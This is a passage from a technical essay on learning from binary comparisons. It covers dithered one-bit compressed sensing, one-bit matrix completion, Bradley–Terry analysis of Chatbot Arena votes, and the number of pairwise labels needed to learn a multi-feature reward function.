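Uniform dither can tell the two vectors apart. On the direction (1, 1) their projections are 1 and 0.5, so with L = 2 the sign is positive 75% of the time for the first and 62.5% for the second. To recover a whole vector x, we multiply each direction by its sign and average the results. For a given direction a, the sign is on average a·x/L, so if the entries of the directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as is the case here, the average tends to x/L. For x = (1, −½) and L = 2 it tends to (0.5, −0.25), and doubling this gives x.

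Dirksen and Mendelson analyse two estimators. The more precise estimator searches for the sparse vector whose signs, computed with the actual thresholds, disagree with the recorded signs in the fewest places. For exactly sparse signals, its error shrinks like k/m, apart from logarithmic factors, even for some heavy-tailed measurements, in which very large entries are fairly common. The range L must be at least a constant times the largest possible length of x plus the typical size of any other noise. That noise must also be no larger than roughly the engineer's target error. There is no guarantee that the search can be done in reasonable time.

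Their other estimator refines the average just described and is efficient to compute. It uses the signs, the directions and L, but not the individual thresholds. It tolerates noise much larger than the target error, as long as L is large enough to cover that noise. The proof excludes heavy-tailed measurements, and for approximately sparse signals the guaranteed error shrinks only like (k/m)^(1/4). *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations* (2020) gets the same dependence on m, also without the individual thresholds.

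### Knowing or choosing the thresholds

The sign of v + τ shows whether v exceeds the threshold −τ. An engineer who knows the threshold therefore learns from each sign which side of it v is on. An engineer who knows only the threshold's distribution has to average many signs to estimate v. The table compares these two for v = 3 and L = 10, along with a third engineer who sets each threshold at the midpoint of the interval left by the previous signs.

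| Thresholds | What the engineer knows | After 10 signs | After 1,000 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | The threshold | v is positive | v is positive |
| Random | Only the distribution | Standard error 3.0 | Standard error 0.3 |
| Random | Every drawn value | Interval about 3.6 wide | Interval about 0.04 wide |
| Halving the interval | Every chosen value | Interval 0.02 wide | Limited by the computer's arithmetic |

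Ten well-chosen thresholds locate v more precisely than a thousand random ones. Knudson and colleagues describe an adaptive scheme for whole vectors whose error falls exponentially with m, but the sensor must do substantial computation between measurements and transmit its thresholds along with the signs. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) adds that the exponential rate has been proved only for Gaussian measurements of sparse signals. Sigma-Delta schemes need less computation. They store a few running values and adjust the thresholds as signals come in. With q stored values, the error falls like 1/m^q.

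These advantages depend on v staying constant. If v fluctuates by 1 between measurements, thresholds of 2.9 and 3.1 can give contradictory results, and the engineer has to return to averaging. Choosing thresholds near v still helps, since those far from it provide almost no information, but the error again falls like 1/√m.

Real signals are rarely exactly sparse. More often, they have a few large entries and many small ones. Engineers call such a signal approximately sparse if its length is at most 1 and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most √k. Before July 2026, the best methods for these signals had errors of about (k/m)^(1/3), far worse than k/m, and nobody knew whether a better method was possible. Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With uniform dither, the corresponding limit is (Lk/m)^(1/3), even if the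 engineer knows every dither value. Halving the error takes eight times as many signs, and a wider dither range increases the error.

Their proof constructs a vector u of about that length that gives exactly the same signs as the zero vector. Only a few of the random thresholds lie close to zero, and they choose u at right angles to the directions of those measurements, so that its projections there are zero. The other thresholds are too far from zero for the projections of such a short vector to cross them. No method can tell u from zero, so its error on at least one of them must be at least half the length of u. The argument requires random measurements without heavy tails, and whether the limit holds for every possible set of measurements is still open. For a signal with n entries that isn't sparse, the error is about n/m.

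They also show that if an adversary flips a fraction β of the signs, the best achievable error rises by an amount proportional to Lβ, and taking more measurements doesn't remove this increase.

The next table collects the rates, leaving out logarithmic factors. The rates with zero thresholds assume Gaussian measurements.

| Thresholds | Signal | Recovers | Error after m signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Exactly sparse | Direction | k/m |
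| Zero | Approximately sparse | Direction | (k/m)^(1/3) |
| Uniform, drawn values known | Exactly sparse | Direction and length | k/m |
| Uniform, drawn values known | Approximately sparse | Direction and length | (Lk/m)^(1/3) |
| Uniform, only L known | Exactly sparse | Direction and length | (k/m)^(1/2) |
| Uniform, only L known | Approximately sparse | Direction and length | (k/m)^(1/4) |
| Adaptive | Exactly sparse | Direction and length | e^(−cm), for some constant c |

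### One-bit matrix completion

Recommendation systems pose a related problem. Viewers' preferences form a grid with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, where each entry measures how much the viewer likes the film. The analyst sees only a thumbs up or down, and only for some entries. She assumes that the grid has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per viewer and per film determine every entry. In the simplest case, each viewer and each film has one number, and an entry is the product of the two.

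*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) points out that, without noise, a low-rank matrix can't be uniquely recovered from the signs of its entries, even if the analyst sees every sign. Suppose each entry is a viewer's number multiplied by a film's number. If the two viewers have 1 and 2 and the two films have 1 and 3, the entries are 1 and 3 for the first viewer and 2 and 6 for the second. If the viewers have 5 and 1 and the films have 2 and 1, the entries are 10 and 5 for the first viewer and 2 and 1 for the second. All the signs are positive in both cases, but the better film and the keener viewer have changed places. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes that the solution still isn't unique if the overall scale is fixed. Each measurement involves a single entry, so its sign doesn't depend on how that entry compares with the others. In compressed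 sensing, each measurement combines several entries, so its sign does depend on their relative sizes.

Suitable random noise makes recovery possible. If normal noise with standard deviation 3 is added to an entry before each thumb is recorded, the four entries of the first grid get a thumbs up 63%, 84%, 75% and 98% of the time. The analyst doesn't have to see each entry many times, because the low rank lets her combine information across entries. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* shows that, under appropriate conditions, a number of signs proportional to the rank times the number of rows is enough to estimate a square grid accurately. Both works compare the noise to dither.

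This is the engineering result closest to fitting a Bradley–Terry model, because nobody designed the noise and the analyst sees only its effect on the signs. It has the same weakness, since the standard method finds the grid that makes the recorded signs most probable, and calculating that probability requires the noise distribution. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding uniform dither. They multiply each sign by L, treat the result as the unseen entry, and fit a grid to these numbers by least squares with a penalty that favors low rank. The method works when the noise distribution is unknown, even if it is heavy-tailed. *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) uses the drawn thresholds themselves. Each sign shows whether an entry lies above or below a known number, and the algorithm searches for a low-rank grid that satisfies all these inequalities. In the paper's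 experiments, this gave better estimates than a standard maximum-likelihood method.

### How closely human error resembles dither

A rater's error, like dither, enters before the sign is taken. Whether the theorems above apply to her labels depends on which other properties her error shares with dither.

Engineers know the distribution of their dither because they chose it. *One-bit Distributed Sensing and Coding for Field Estimation in Sensor Networks* distinguishes dither on this basis from ordinary noise, whose distribution may be unknown. For a rater's errors, the normal or logistic curve is an assumption, and a wrong shape distorts even the ratios between gaps. If the real errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5, gaps of 3 and 6 produce win rates of 73% and 88%. An analyst who assumes uniform errors with L = 10 would estimate those gaps as 4.5 and 7.7, making the larger gap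 1.7 times the smaller one when it is really twice as large. Every method that infers size from unseen noise needs the noise distribution, but methods that use known thresholds don't, and neither does recovering direction with zero thresholds.

Engineers also choose the amplitude of dither, setting L to cover the largest value they expect. For random dither, *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* reports a guarantee that requires a known upper limit on the signal's length. *Tuning-free one-bit covariance estimation using data-driven dithering* sets the amplitude from the data instead. All the results with uniform thresholds require the noise to match the range, while an engineer with adaptive thresholds can move them if the signs are all the same. Nobody adjusts a rater's noise scale to suit the pair she is comparing, so measuring a large gap can take millions of labels.

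Dither is independent of the signal, and the formula v/L requires this independence. If the noise depends on the signal, unequal gaps can look equal, as with Thurstone's three handwriting specimens. Raters' noise does seem to vary with the pair and the person. All the methods that use only the distribution of the noise rely on independence. If the engineer knows the thresholds themselves, each sign gives a correct inequality however the threshold arose. Adaptive thresholds, for example, depend on the signal by design because they are set using earlier signs. The theorems about random known thresholds still assume independence, to ensure that the thresholds spread over the whole range.

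Finally, an engineer can record every value of the dither and use it in the reconstruction, but nobody can look up the error in a human judgment, not even the person who made it. This rules out the normal shifts of Knudson and colleagues, the more precise estimator of Dirksen and Mendelson, the inequalities for matrix completion and every adaptive scheme. The remaining methods are the average-sign formula, the efficient estimator of Dirksen and Mendelson, the estimators of Chen, Wang and colleagues, and maximum-likelihood matrix completion. However, these depend most on a known distribution, a suitable amplitude and independence.

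An analyst could restore all of these properties by adding her own dither to the rater's error, as in the example with errors of −2 and +18. The dither would have to take effect before the rater chooses, for instance as a randomly drawn payment attached to one option, or through a comparison with an anchor of known value. Randomly flipping labels afterward does not work, because if the analyst flips 10% of a unanimous set of labels, the better item wins 90% of the time whether the gap is 7 or 700.

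## Ranking language models from Chatbot Arena votes

If raters always prefer one item to another, their comparisons with other items can still reveal how far apart the two are. An item of middling quality may be close enough to both that raters sometimes disagree on how it compares with each, which makes the gap measurable. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes, is a well-known source of comparisons among many items.

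### Votes and scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces the project to LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities that launched the site in 2023. The project has since become a company. The leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November used 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and the top two models scored 1,527 and 1,520.

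In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compute such scores by treating each model's score as its reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site doesn't show all pairs equally often. Its early system favored pairs for which one more vote would most improve the estimates, usually models of similar quality. To correct for this, they weight each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of being shown.

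Arena's scale follows the chess convention that 400 points represent odds of ten to one, so one noise unit is about 174 points. The top model leads the runner-up by 7 points, or 0.04 noise units, so it should win about 51% of the decisive votes (those that pick a winner) between them. If Arena used only battles between those two models, it would need about 10,000 decisive votes to make the lead twice its standard error.

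Fitting all the scores together uses the votes far more efficiently than estimating each pair's gap separately, because two models' records against the same opponents also help show which is better. Suppose all 427 models were about equally good and each of the 90,951 possible pairs had 100 decisive votes. The votes on one pair alone would measure its gap with a standard error of 35 points. All 9.1 million votes together would reduce this to 2.4 points. But this gain depends on assuming that one number per model explains every win rate.

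Chiang and colleagues use confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples even if the real win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the intervals are for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which may not reproduce those win rates. Arena also uses the intervals to report a range of ranks for each language model. A model's best possible rank, for example, is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

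### Measuring a large gap in steps

Suppose one model is 10 noise units better than another, and we want to measure the gap with a standard error of 1. By the formula for a single pair, direct comparison requires 1/(p(1−p)), or about 22,000 labels. Even this is an underestimate, because there is a 37% chance that the weaker model never wins in those labels, which makes the estimated gap infinite.

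Now suppose four other models are evenly spaced between the two. Each of the five steps is 2 noise units, and the better model wins 88% of the time. With about 48 labels per step, the estimate of each step has a variance of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the variances add, so the estimate of the whole gap has a variance of 1. This takes about 240 labels, roughly a ninetieth of what direct comparison needs. The chance that at least one step has no upsets is only about 1%.

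In general, measuring a gap of D noise units in steps of size x takes about

D² / (x² p(1−p))

labels for a standard error of 1, where p is the win rate at each step. The best step maximizes x²p(1−p), the same expression that determined the best amount of noise for a single pair. It is therefore 2.4 noise units.

| Number of steps | Size of each step | Better model's win rate | Labels in all |
|---|---|---|---|
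| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 240 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,000 |

A hundred tiny steps are worse than one big one, because each is nearly a tie and the errors accumulate.

Comparing two models through intermediate ones also makes the estimated gap depend much less on the choice of link function. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry curves nearly agree at a win rate of 88%, so after the usual conversion both give a total gap of 10.0 over the five steps. If the analyst instead compared the two models directly and found a win rate of 99.995%, Bradley–Terry would give a gap of 10 and Thurstone only 6.7.

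However, the noise scale must be the same at every step. Suppose raters judge the top two steps with half as much noise as the others, perhaps because the models there differ in only one obvious respect. Each of those steps then looks like 4 noise units instead of 2, and the total comes to 14 instead of 10. More labels make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. The error can't be detected from the win rates in the chain, because each one looks ordinary on its own.

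Arena can't avoid such chains because it retires models from battles, for instance when a newer version appears, and voters can never directly compare a retired model with one that arrived later. The difference between their scores comes entirely from models that overlapped with both, or from longer chains. That difference is accurate only to the extent that visitors in different years judged on the same scale.

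### How many labels a list needs

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how precisely any method can estimate the scores of a whole list. There are d items and n labels, and the analyst chooses the pairs in advance. She knows the link function and the noise scale σ, and she knows that all scores lie between −B and B. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. Shah and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the sum of the squared errors in the scores is at least a constant times

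σ²d²/n

whichever pairs she compares. For a good choice of pairs, the maximum-likelihood fit achieves this rate, apart from a constant factor that depends on B/σ.

The average squared error per item is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of labels. Doubling the number of items therefore requires twice as many labels for the same precision, although the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. The analyst doesn't have to compare every pair, but she must choose carefully which ones to compare.

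A comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that raters compare. The next table gives Shah and colleagues' rates for five graphs. Its last column gives the standard error, in noise units, of the gap between two models that are far apart in the graph. This column uses the large-sample formula and assumes 100 nearly equal models, with 10,000 labels spread evenly over the compared pairs.

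| Which pairs raters compare | Total squared error | Standard error of a distant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | d²/n | 0.20 |
| One model with each of the others | d²/n | 0.28 |
| Neighbours around a ring | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 1.0 |
| All pairs within two halves, and one pair linking them | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 1.0 |
| Neighbours along a line | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 2.0 |

In the fourth design, the linking pair gets only about four of the 10,000 labels, and almost all of the error comes from that pair. A sparse graph without such a bottleneck can still be good. Shah and colleagues show that comparing each item with a fixed number of others also achieves d²/n if the graph is an expander, meaning that every group of items has many links to the rest.

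Shah and colleagues also compare one-bit labels with ratings in which the rater reports the size of the gap, with normally distributed error. The estimation error depends on the number of items and labels in the same way for both, differing only by a constant factor. Asking raters to pick the best of a handful of items doesn't change the rate either. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the comparison graph also affects the estimation error in the same way for labels and reported gaps. The lower bounds in Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* confirm one direction of this conjecture.

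The constant hides the effect of large gaps. If B has no upper limit, neither does the minimax error, because raters may never disagree about some pairs. Gap size also explains why the line of neighbours is the worst design in the table, even though measuring in steps was efficient earlier. The 100 models in the table are nearly equal, so every comparison is informative and comparisons between non-neighbours help. When the scores span 10 noise units, comparing the top model with the bottom one provides almost no information.

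Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2022) analyses a compromise between the two designs. The scores of d items are evenly spaced from −B to B, in noise units, and raters compare each item only with those at most W places away. Shah and colleagues' guarantee for the squared error contains the factor e^(4B), whichever pairs raters compare. Bong and Rinaldo replace it with e^(4BW/d), which depends on the largest score gap between compared items. If the scores run from −5 to 5 and W is a fifth of the list, the factor falls from 485 million to 55. Both numbers come from worst-case guarantees and are not counts of labels, but in simulations with 100 items, the newer bound tracked the growth of the actual error much more closely. A larger W lets raters compare more distant items directly but adds more one-sided comparisons, so W can be too large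 as well as too small.

Even when the average error is low, one model can be badly misplaced. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) obtains a similar improvement for the largest error in any item's score. Its bound grows exponentially with the largest score gap among the compared pairs but, with suitable tuning, depends only logarithmically on the largest gap in the whole list.

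With finite data, the plain Bradley–Terry fit may not exist. Bong and Rinaldo recall Zermelo and Ford's condition that, however the items are divided into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. An undefeated model violates this condition, and fitting then pushes its score to infinity. A group of new models that has never lost to an old one also violates it, even if the new models often beat one another.

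### Testing for a common scale

All these rates assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Checking this requires at least three language models that have all been compared with one another, because any win rate between two models corresponds to some gap in their scores. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each at odds of 1.5 to one, the odds multiply to 2.25 to one, and A should beat C 69% of the time.

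Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.41, 0.41 and −0.41. Under Bradley–Terry, each is a difference between two scores, so they must sum to zero: (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Here they sum to 0.41, so no three scores can reproduce the win rates. Xing states more generally that when every compared pair has a win rate strictly between 0 and 1, exact scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle in the comparison graph.

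Preferences can fail the test and still have a consistent order, as in the example, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The win rates there don't fit a common scale, but they satisfy strong transitivity, since A beats C as often as it beats B and as often as B beats C. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *Feeling the Bern*, note that models assuming only strong transitivity often fit comparison data very well.

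The analyst can divide the log odds into a scalar part, which a set of scores can reproduce, and a cyclic remainder, which scores can't capture. With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the cyclic part on each pair is a third of the sum of the log odds around the cycle, or 0.135. This leaves a scalar part of 0.27 for A over B, 0.27 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C, which correspond to win rates of 57%, 57% and 63% instead of the true 60%. The cyclic share is the fraction of the total squared log odds that comes from the cyclic part, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. In this example it is one ninth, or 11%.

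Xing also shows how much information about the votes is lost with the best scores. When the log odds are small, the loss per comparison, in bits, is about 0.18 times the average squared cyclic part. In the example, the loss is 0.0033 bits.

### The cyclic part of Arena's votes

In July 2026 Xing applied this test to a public set of 57,477 Arena battles. He dropped the 31% that were ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Thirty-two scores have 31 independent gaps, so the 74 win rates could deviate from the scores in the remaining 43 independent ways.

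Some contradiction is inevitable, because observed win rates are never exact. To estimate how much chance would produce, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number of votes on each pair, and computed the cyclic share of each set. The share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the simulated sets. The real votes had a cyclic share of 4.2% (p = 0.008), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and a single score per model doesn't fully describe these votes.

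The best scores fit the votes closely, losing 0.0034 bits per comparison, almost the same as in the three-model example. Much of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing estimates it at 0.0013 bits after a rough correction. Near an even split, that corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in a win rate, which hardly matters for predicting which model wins the next battle.

The result depends somewhat on how Xing treats the data. With a minimum of 50 votes per pair the p-value is 0.046, and with 200 it is 0.008 again. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens the result to p = 0.06, and also including sparsely compared pairs removes its significance altogether. Xing suggests that the many ties dilute the signal, but dropping them is also a choice, and the evidence would be stronger if it didn't depend on it. The analysis also covers only the pairs that Arena chose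 to show often.

Even when the cyclic part is genuine, its cause is unclear. Xing attributes it to people paying more attention to some comparisons than to others, but pooling different prompts can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for conversation. At code, A is 3 noise units better than B, and B equals C. At conversation, A equals B, and B is 3 units better than C. Each kind of prompt fits Bradley–Terry exactly, and A is 3 units better than C at both. In the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. The first two log odds add up to 1.95, whereas Bradley–Terry requires their sum to equal the third, which is 3.

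*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gives more direct evidence that the noise scale varies. It used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether similar models are easier to compare. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. The effect remained after checks for ties, prompts, topics and timing.

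Thurstone's general formula allows for this. Two versions of a model tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, so the impressions they make are correlated, which reduces the noise in the comparison. If unrelated models made uncorrelated impressions, a correlation of about 0.47 between versions would produce a factor of 1.37.

This finding affects measurement in steps, because successive versions of one model are natural steps between an old system and a new one. If the factor of 1.37 applies to the log odds, five true steps of 2 noise units would add up to 13.7 instead of 10. But when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the fit for family relationships, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. The order of models inferred from the votes is therefore more robust than the distances between them.

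When models are close, even a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model can change their order. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) compares the Bradley–Terry ranking with the Borda ranking, which orders items by their average win rate against all the others. It shows that, for n items, a departure from Bradley–Terry of order 1/√n can be enough to make the two rankings disagree. It also finds that the smallest departure a test can reliably detect shrinks like 1/√(nk), where k is the number of comparisons per pair. With enough data, a test will therefore reject Bradley–Terry even when the departure makes no practical difference, so the size of the departure is more useful than the p-value.

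### Why a good fit doesn't show that scores measure value

The cycle test checks votes only against other votes. Suppose A's answers are better than B's by one noise unit, but B writes longer answers, and visitors' preference for length gives B a bonus of 1.5 units. B then wins most of the votes. If every model gets such a bonus, the bonuses cancel around every cycle just as the rewards do. As Xing points out, the votes then fit Bradley–Terry exactly, and each model's score is the sum of its quality and its bonus.

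LMArena, as the company was then called, addresses this with style-controlled leaderboards, which add features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. This can separate the effect of length from the rest of the score. But whether length is a matter of style or makes answers more useful can't be determined from the votes, so someone has to decide.

The gap between two scores also doesn't show how much better the answers are. One model might be slightly better than its rival on every prompt and win 55% of the time on each. Another might equal the rival on nine prompts in ten and be overwhelmingly better on the tenth, so it would also win 55% of the time overall. Both would lead the rival by 35 points, but someone who regularly sends prompts like the tenth would benefit far more from the second model.

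The scores also can't show whether the answers are good, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted votes between models unchanged. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when that share was still rising, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so the comparisons between models didn't show that visitors had become harder to satisfy.

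## A reward with many features

The Arena leaderboard gives each language model a single score, so it can't rate a model that nobody has voted on. A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. It can do this if the reward depends on features that old and new answers share, such as accuracy and clarity. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

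where x₁ to x_d are the answer's d features and the weights w₁ to w_d set how much each feature matters. The analyst knows the features and has to learn the weights.

### Comparisons as cuts

Suppose that the reward depends only on accuracy and clarity, with positive weights w₁ and w₂. A rater who makes no errors prefers an answer that is one point more accurate and two points less clear than the alternative. The reward gap is w₁ − 2w₂, so w₁ must be more than twice w₂. She then rejects an answer that is one point more accurate and three points less clear than the alternative, so w₁ must be less than three times w₂.

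With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a sheet of paper, and each comparison corresponds to a line through the origin. The label indicates which side of the line the true weights are on. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with d features it becomes a hyperplane of d − 1 dimensions. Its tilt depends only on how the two answers' features differ. After many labels, the weights consistent with all of them form a narrow cone. As in one-bit compressed sensing with zero thresholds, noiseless labels can narrow the cone but can't determine how far the weights are from the origin. Bradley–Terry noise makes that distance identifiable, in units of the noise scale.

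Now the analyst asks about an answer that is two points more accurate and two points less clear. The rater must prefer it, because w₁ is already known to exceed w₂. Her label therefore adds no information about the weights, although it takes as much effort to collect as each of the other two.

### Counting bits

If a reward function has 100 features and each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in a known range, locating one weight to within a hundredth of its range takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Locating all 100 weights takes 664 bits, so the analyst would need 664 labels even if every label provided a full bit.

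Noisy labels provide much less information. When the reward gap is one noise unit, someone who knew all the weights could predict the winner only 73% of the time. The rater's noise accounts for 0.84 bits of the label's uncertainty, which leaves at most 0.16 bits about the weights. At that rate, getting 664 bits takes at least about 4,200 labels.

Choosing comparisons at random requires far more of them. The best possible squared error in the estimated gaps is proportional to d/n for n labels. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts from this rate. To turn the rate into a number of labels, suppose that the feature differences are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the weights lie between −0.17 and 0.17 noise units, so that the typical gap is about one noise unit. The usual large-sample formula then gives each estimated weight a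 standard error of about 2.2/√n.

| Precision, as a share of each weight's range | Bits needed | Floor at 0.16 bits per label | Random comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 332 | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 664 | 4,200 | 420,000 |
| 0.1% | 997 | 6,200 | 42 million |

Each extra decimal place adds about 2,100 labels to the floor, but multiplies the number of random comparisons by 100.

### Redundant questions

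Much of the difference comes from questions whose answers the analyst could nearly have worked out. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) shows that this happens even without noise, for a slightly different model. In this model, a person has an ideal point in feature space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. This suits features such as sweetness, where too much can be as bad as too little. Each comparison again cuts the space with a hyperplane, but the hyperplane is now halfway between the two items and need not pass through the origin, so noiseless labels can locate the ideal point itself and not just its direction.

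Their lower bound comes from counting pieces. Suppose the ideal point lies within a known radius, and the analyst wants any two points that fit the same labels to be closer together than 1% of that radius. In 100 dimensions, she must cut the region into at least 200¹⁰⁰ pieces, or 764 bits. Each comparison cuts the space along a hyperplane, and m hyperplanes fixed in advance cut d-dimensional space into at most (em/d)^d pieces, where e is 2.718. She therefore needs at least about 7,400 comparisons. Even though the rater never errs, each comparison provides only about a tenth of a bit on average, because almost all of the 2⁷⁴⁰⁰ conceivable label patterns are geometrically impossible.

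In general, the number of comparisons in a fixed set must grow like d/ε to reach a precision of ε. Massimino and Davenport prove that random items achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if their spread suits the region. If the items lie too close to the centre, all the cuts pass near it, and the comparisons can't determine how far away the ideal point is. If the items are too spread out, most cuts miss the region. Choosing the range of a dither involves much the same trade-off.

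When raters are noisy, questions become redundant more gradually. In the example with 100 weights, the gap between two new answers is uncertain by about 0.34 noise units after 4,200 random labels and 0.034 after 420,000. The winner of the next comparison is still in doubt, but almost entirely because of the rater's noise. The next label adds about 0.017 bits after 4,200 labels and 0.00017 after 420,000.

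### Fano's inequality

The bit count doesn't specify how often the analyst may be wrong. Fano's inequality does. Suppose that the true reward function is one of M equally likely candidates, and the analyst has to name it after n labels. Then

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (nI + 1) / log₂ M.

Here log₂ M is her initial uncertainty in bits, and I is the most information one label can provide about which candidate is right. After n labels, at least log₂ M − nI bits of uncertainty remain. The 1 is the most information, in bits, that she could gain from being told whether her guess is right. Once she is told, no uncertainty remains if she was right, and at most log₂ M bits remain if she was wrong. Her uncertainty before being told is therefore at most 1 + P(wrong) × log₂ M. Combining the two bounds and rearranging gives the inequality.

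Xing proves a version for comparison labels that limits the information by how much the label probabilities differ between any two candidates. This limit holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

If each of the 100 weights can take one of 100 values, M is 100¹⁰⁰ and log₂ M is 664. At 0.16 bits per label, an analyst who stops after 2,000 labels names the wrong candidate at least 52% of the time. She needs at least 3,700 labels to be right 90% of the time.

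We get a much stronger result from a different set of candidates, in which each weight has one of only two values. The values are 0.0068 apart, just far enough that an estimate within 1% of the weight's range can distinguish them. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so there are only 100 bits to learn. But the candidates are so similar that a label provides at most about 0.0002 bits when the answers' features differ as much as in the table. Identifying the right candidate 90% of the time therefore takes at least 430,000 labels. This is close to the table's figure for random comparisons, so that figure is not due to an inefficient estimator.

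Fano's inequality limits what any method can achieve. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error when the labels are fitted by maximum likelihood. With N candidate rewards and T comparisons, the squared errors in the estimated gaps, summed over all compared pairs, stay below a constant times ln(NT/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound again depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

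### Choosing the questions

If the rater makes no errors, choosing each comparison in light of earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed. Massimino and Davenport describe a scheme in which, after each stage, the analyst centres the next set of items on her current estimate and halves their spread, so that the new cuts pass through the region still in doubt. The number of comparisons then grows like d log d × log(1/ε) instead of d/ε. Going from 1% precision to 0.1% takes about 43% more comparisons instead of ten times as many.

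*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies weighted sums with non-negative weights that add up to one. Its algorithm runs a binary search along each dimension. Learning 100 weights with a total error of 0.01 takes about 890 questions if each one halves the remaining range. The analyst must be able to construct options with whatever features the search needs, which is easy when the options are lists of numbers but hard when they are essays.

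Without that choice, noiseless labels may never reveal the weights. In an example from Ge and colleagues, one option in each pair is better on every feature. That option wins whatever the weights are, so the labels contain no information about them. The analyst can still predict the winners of future pairs of this kind without knowing the weights. Ge and colleagues show that, in general, noiseless labels on random pairs are enough to predict new labels from the same source, and that the number required grows only in proportion to the number of features.

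Noise can make these one-sided pairs informative. Suppose one answer is better by two noise units in accuracy and by one in clarity. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, the gap is 1.7 and the better answer wins 85% of the time. Swapping the weights reduces the gap to 1.3 and the win rate to 79%. About 900 labels on this pair would distinguish the two weightings with 99% reliability. As with a single pair of essays, the inference depends on knowing the link function.

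However, noise also removes most of the advantage of choosing which questions to ask. A binary search looks for the point at which two options tie, and near a tie the labels are almost random. Ge and colleagues handle this by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With 100 weights, a total error of 0.01 and a noise scale of 1, the search has to detect gaps of about 0.001 between options, where the better option wins 50.025% of the time. Under their formula, they would have to repeat each question more than 60 million times.

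A better algorithm would need fewer labels, but Fisher information limits how many it could save. One label's information about the weights is p(1−p) multiplied by the squares and products of the feature differences. The factor p(1−p) can't exceed 0.25, and random comparisons in the table's example already average about 0.21. Choosing comparisons perfectly would therefore save at most about a sixth of the labels, if the features still differ by the same total amount.

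Choosing which pairs to compare helps more if the analyst can make the features differ by more. She might pair a far more accurate answer with a far clearer one, so that the two differences nearly cancel. If all the feature differences are ten times as large but the reward gap stays small, she needs only about a hundredth as many labels. This assumes that raters are no noisier on such pairs than on others. Arena's voters were noisier when they compared dissimilar models, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

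### When few features matter

Someone buying a phone may care about its price, camera and interface but ignore a hundred other attributes. If only 5 of 100 features matter, identifying which 5 takes 26 bits and measuring their weights to 1% takes another 33. The total is 59 bits instead of 664, and the minimum number of labels falls to about 370.

Yao and colleagues prove that the best possible error rate improves in a similar way. If at most k of the d weights are nonzero, the squared error falls as

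(k/n) log(d/k)

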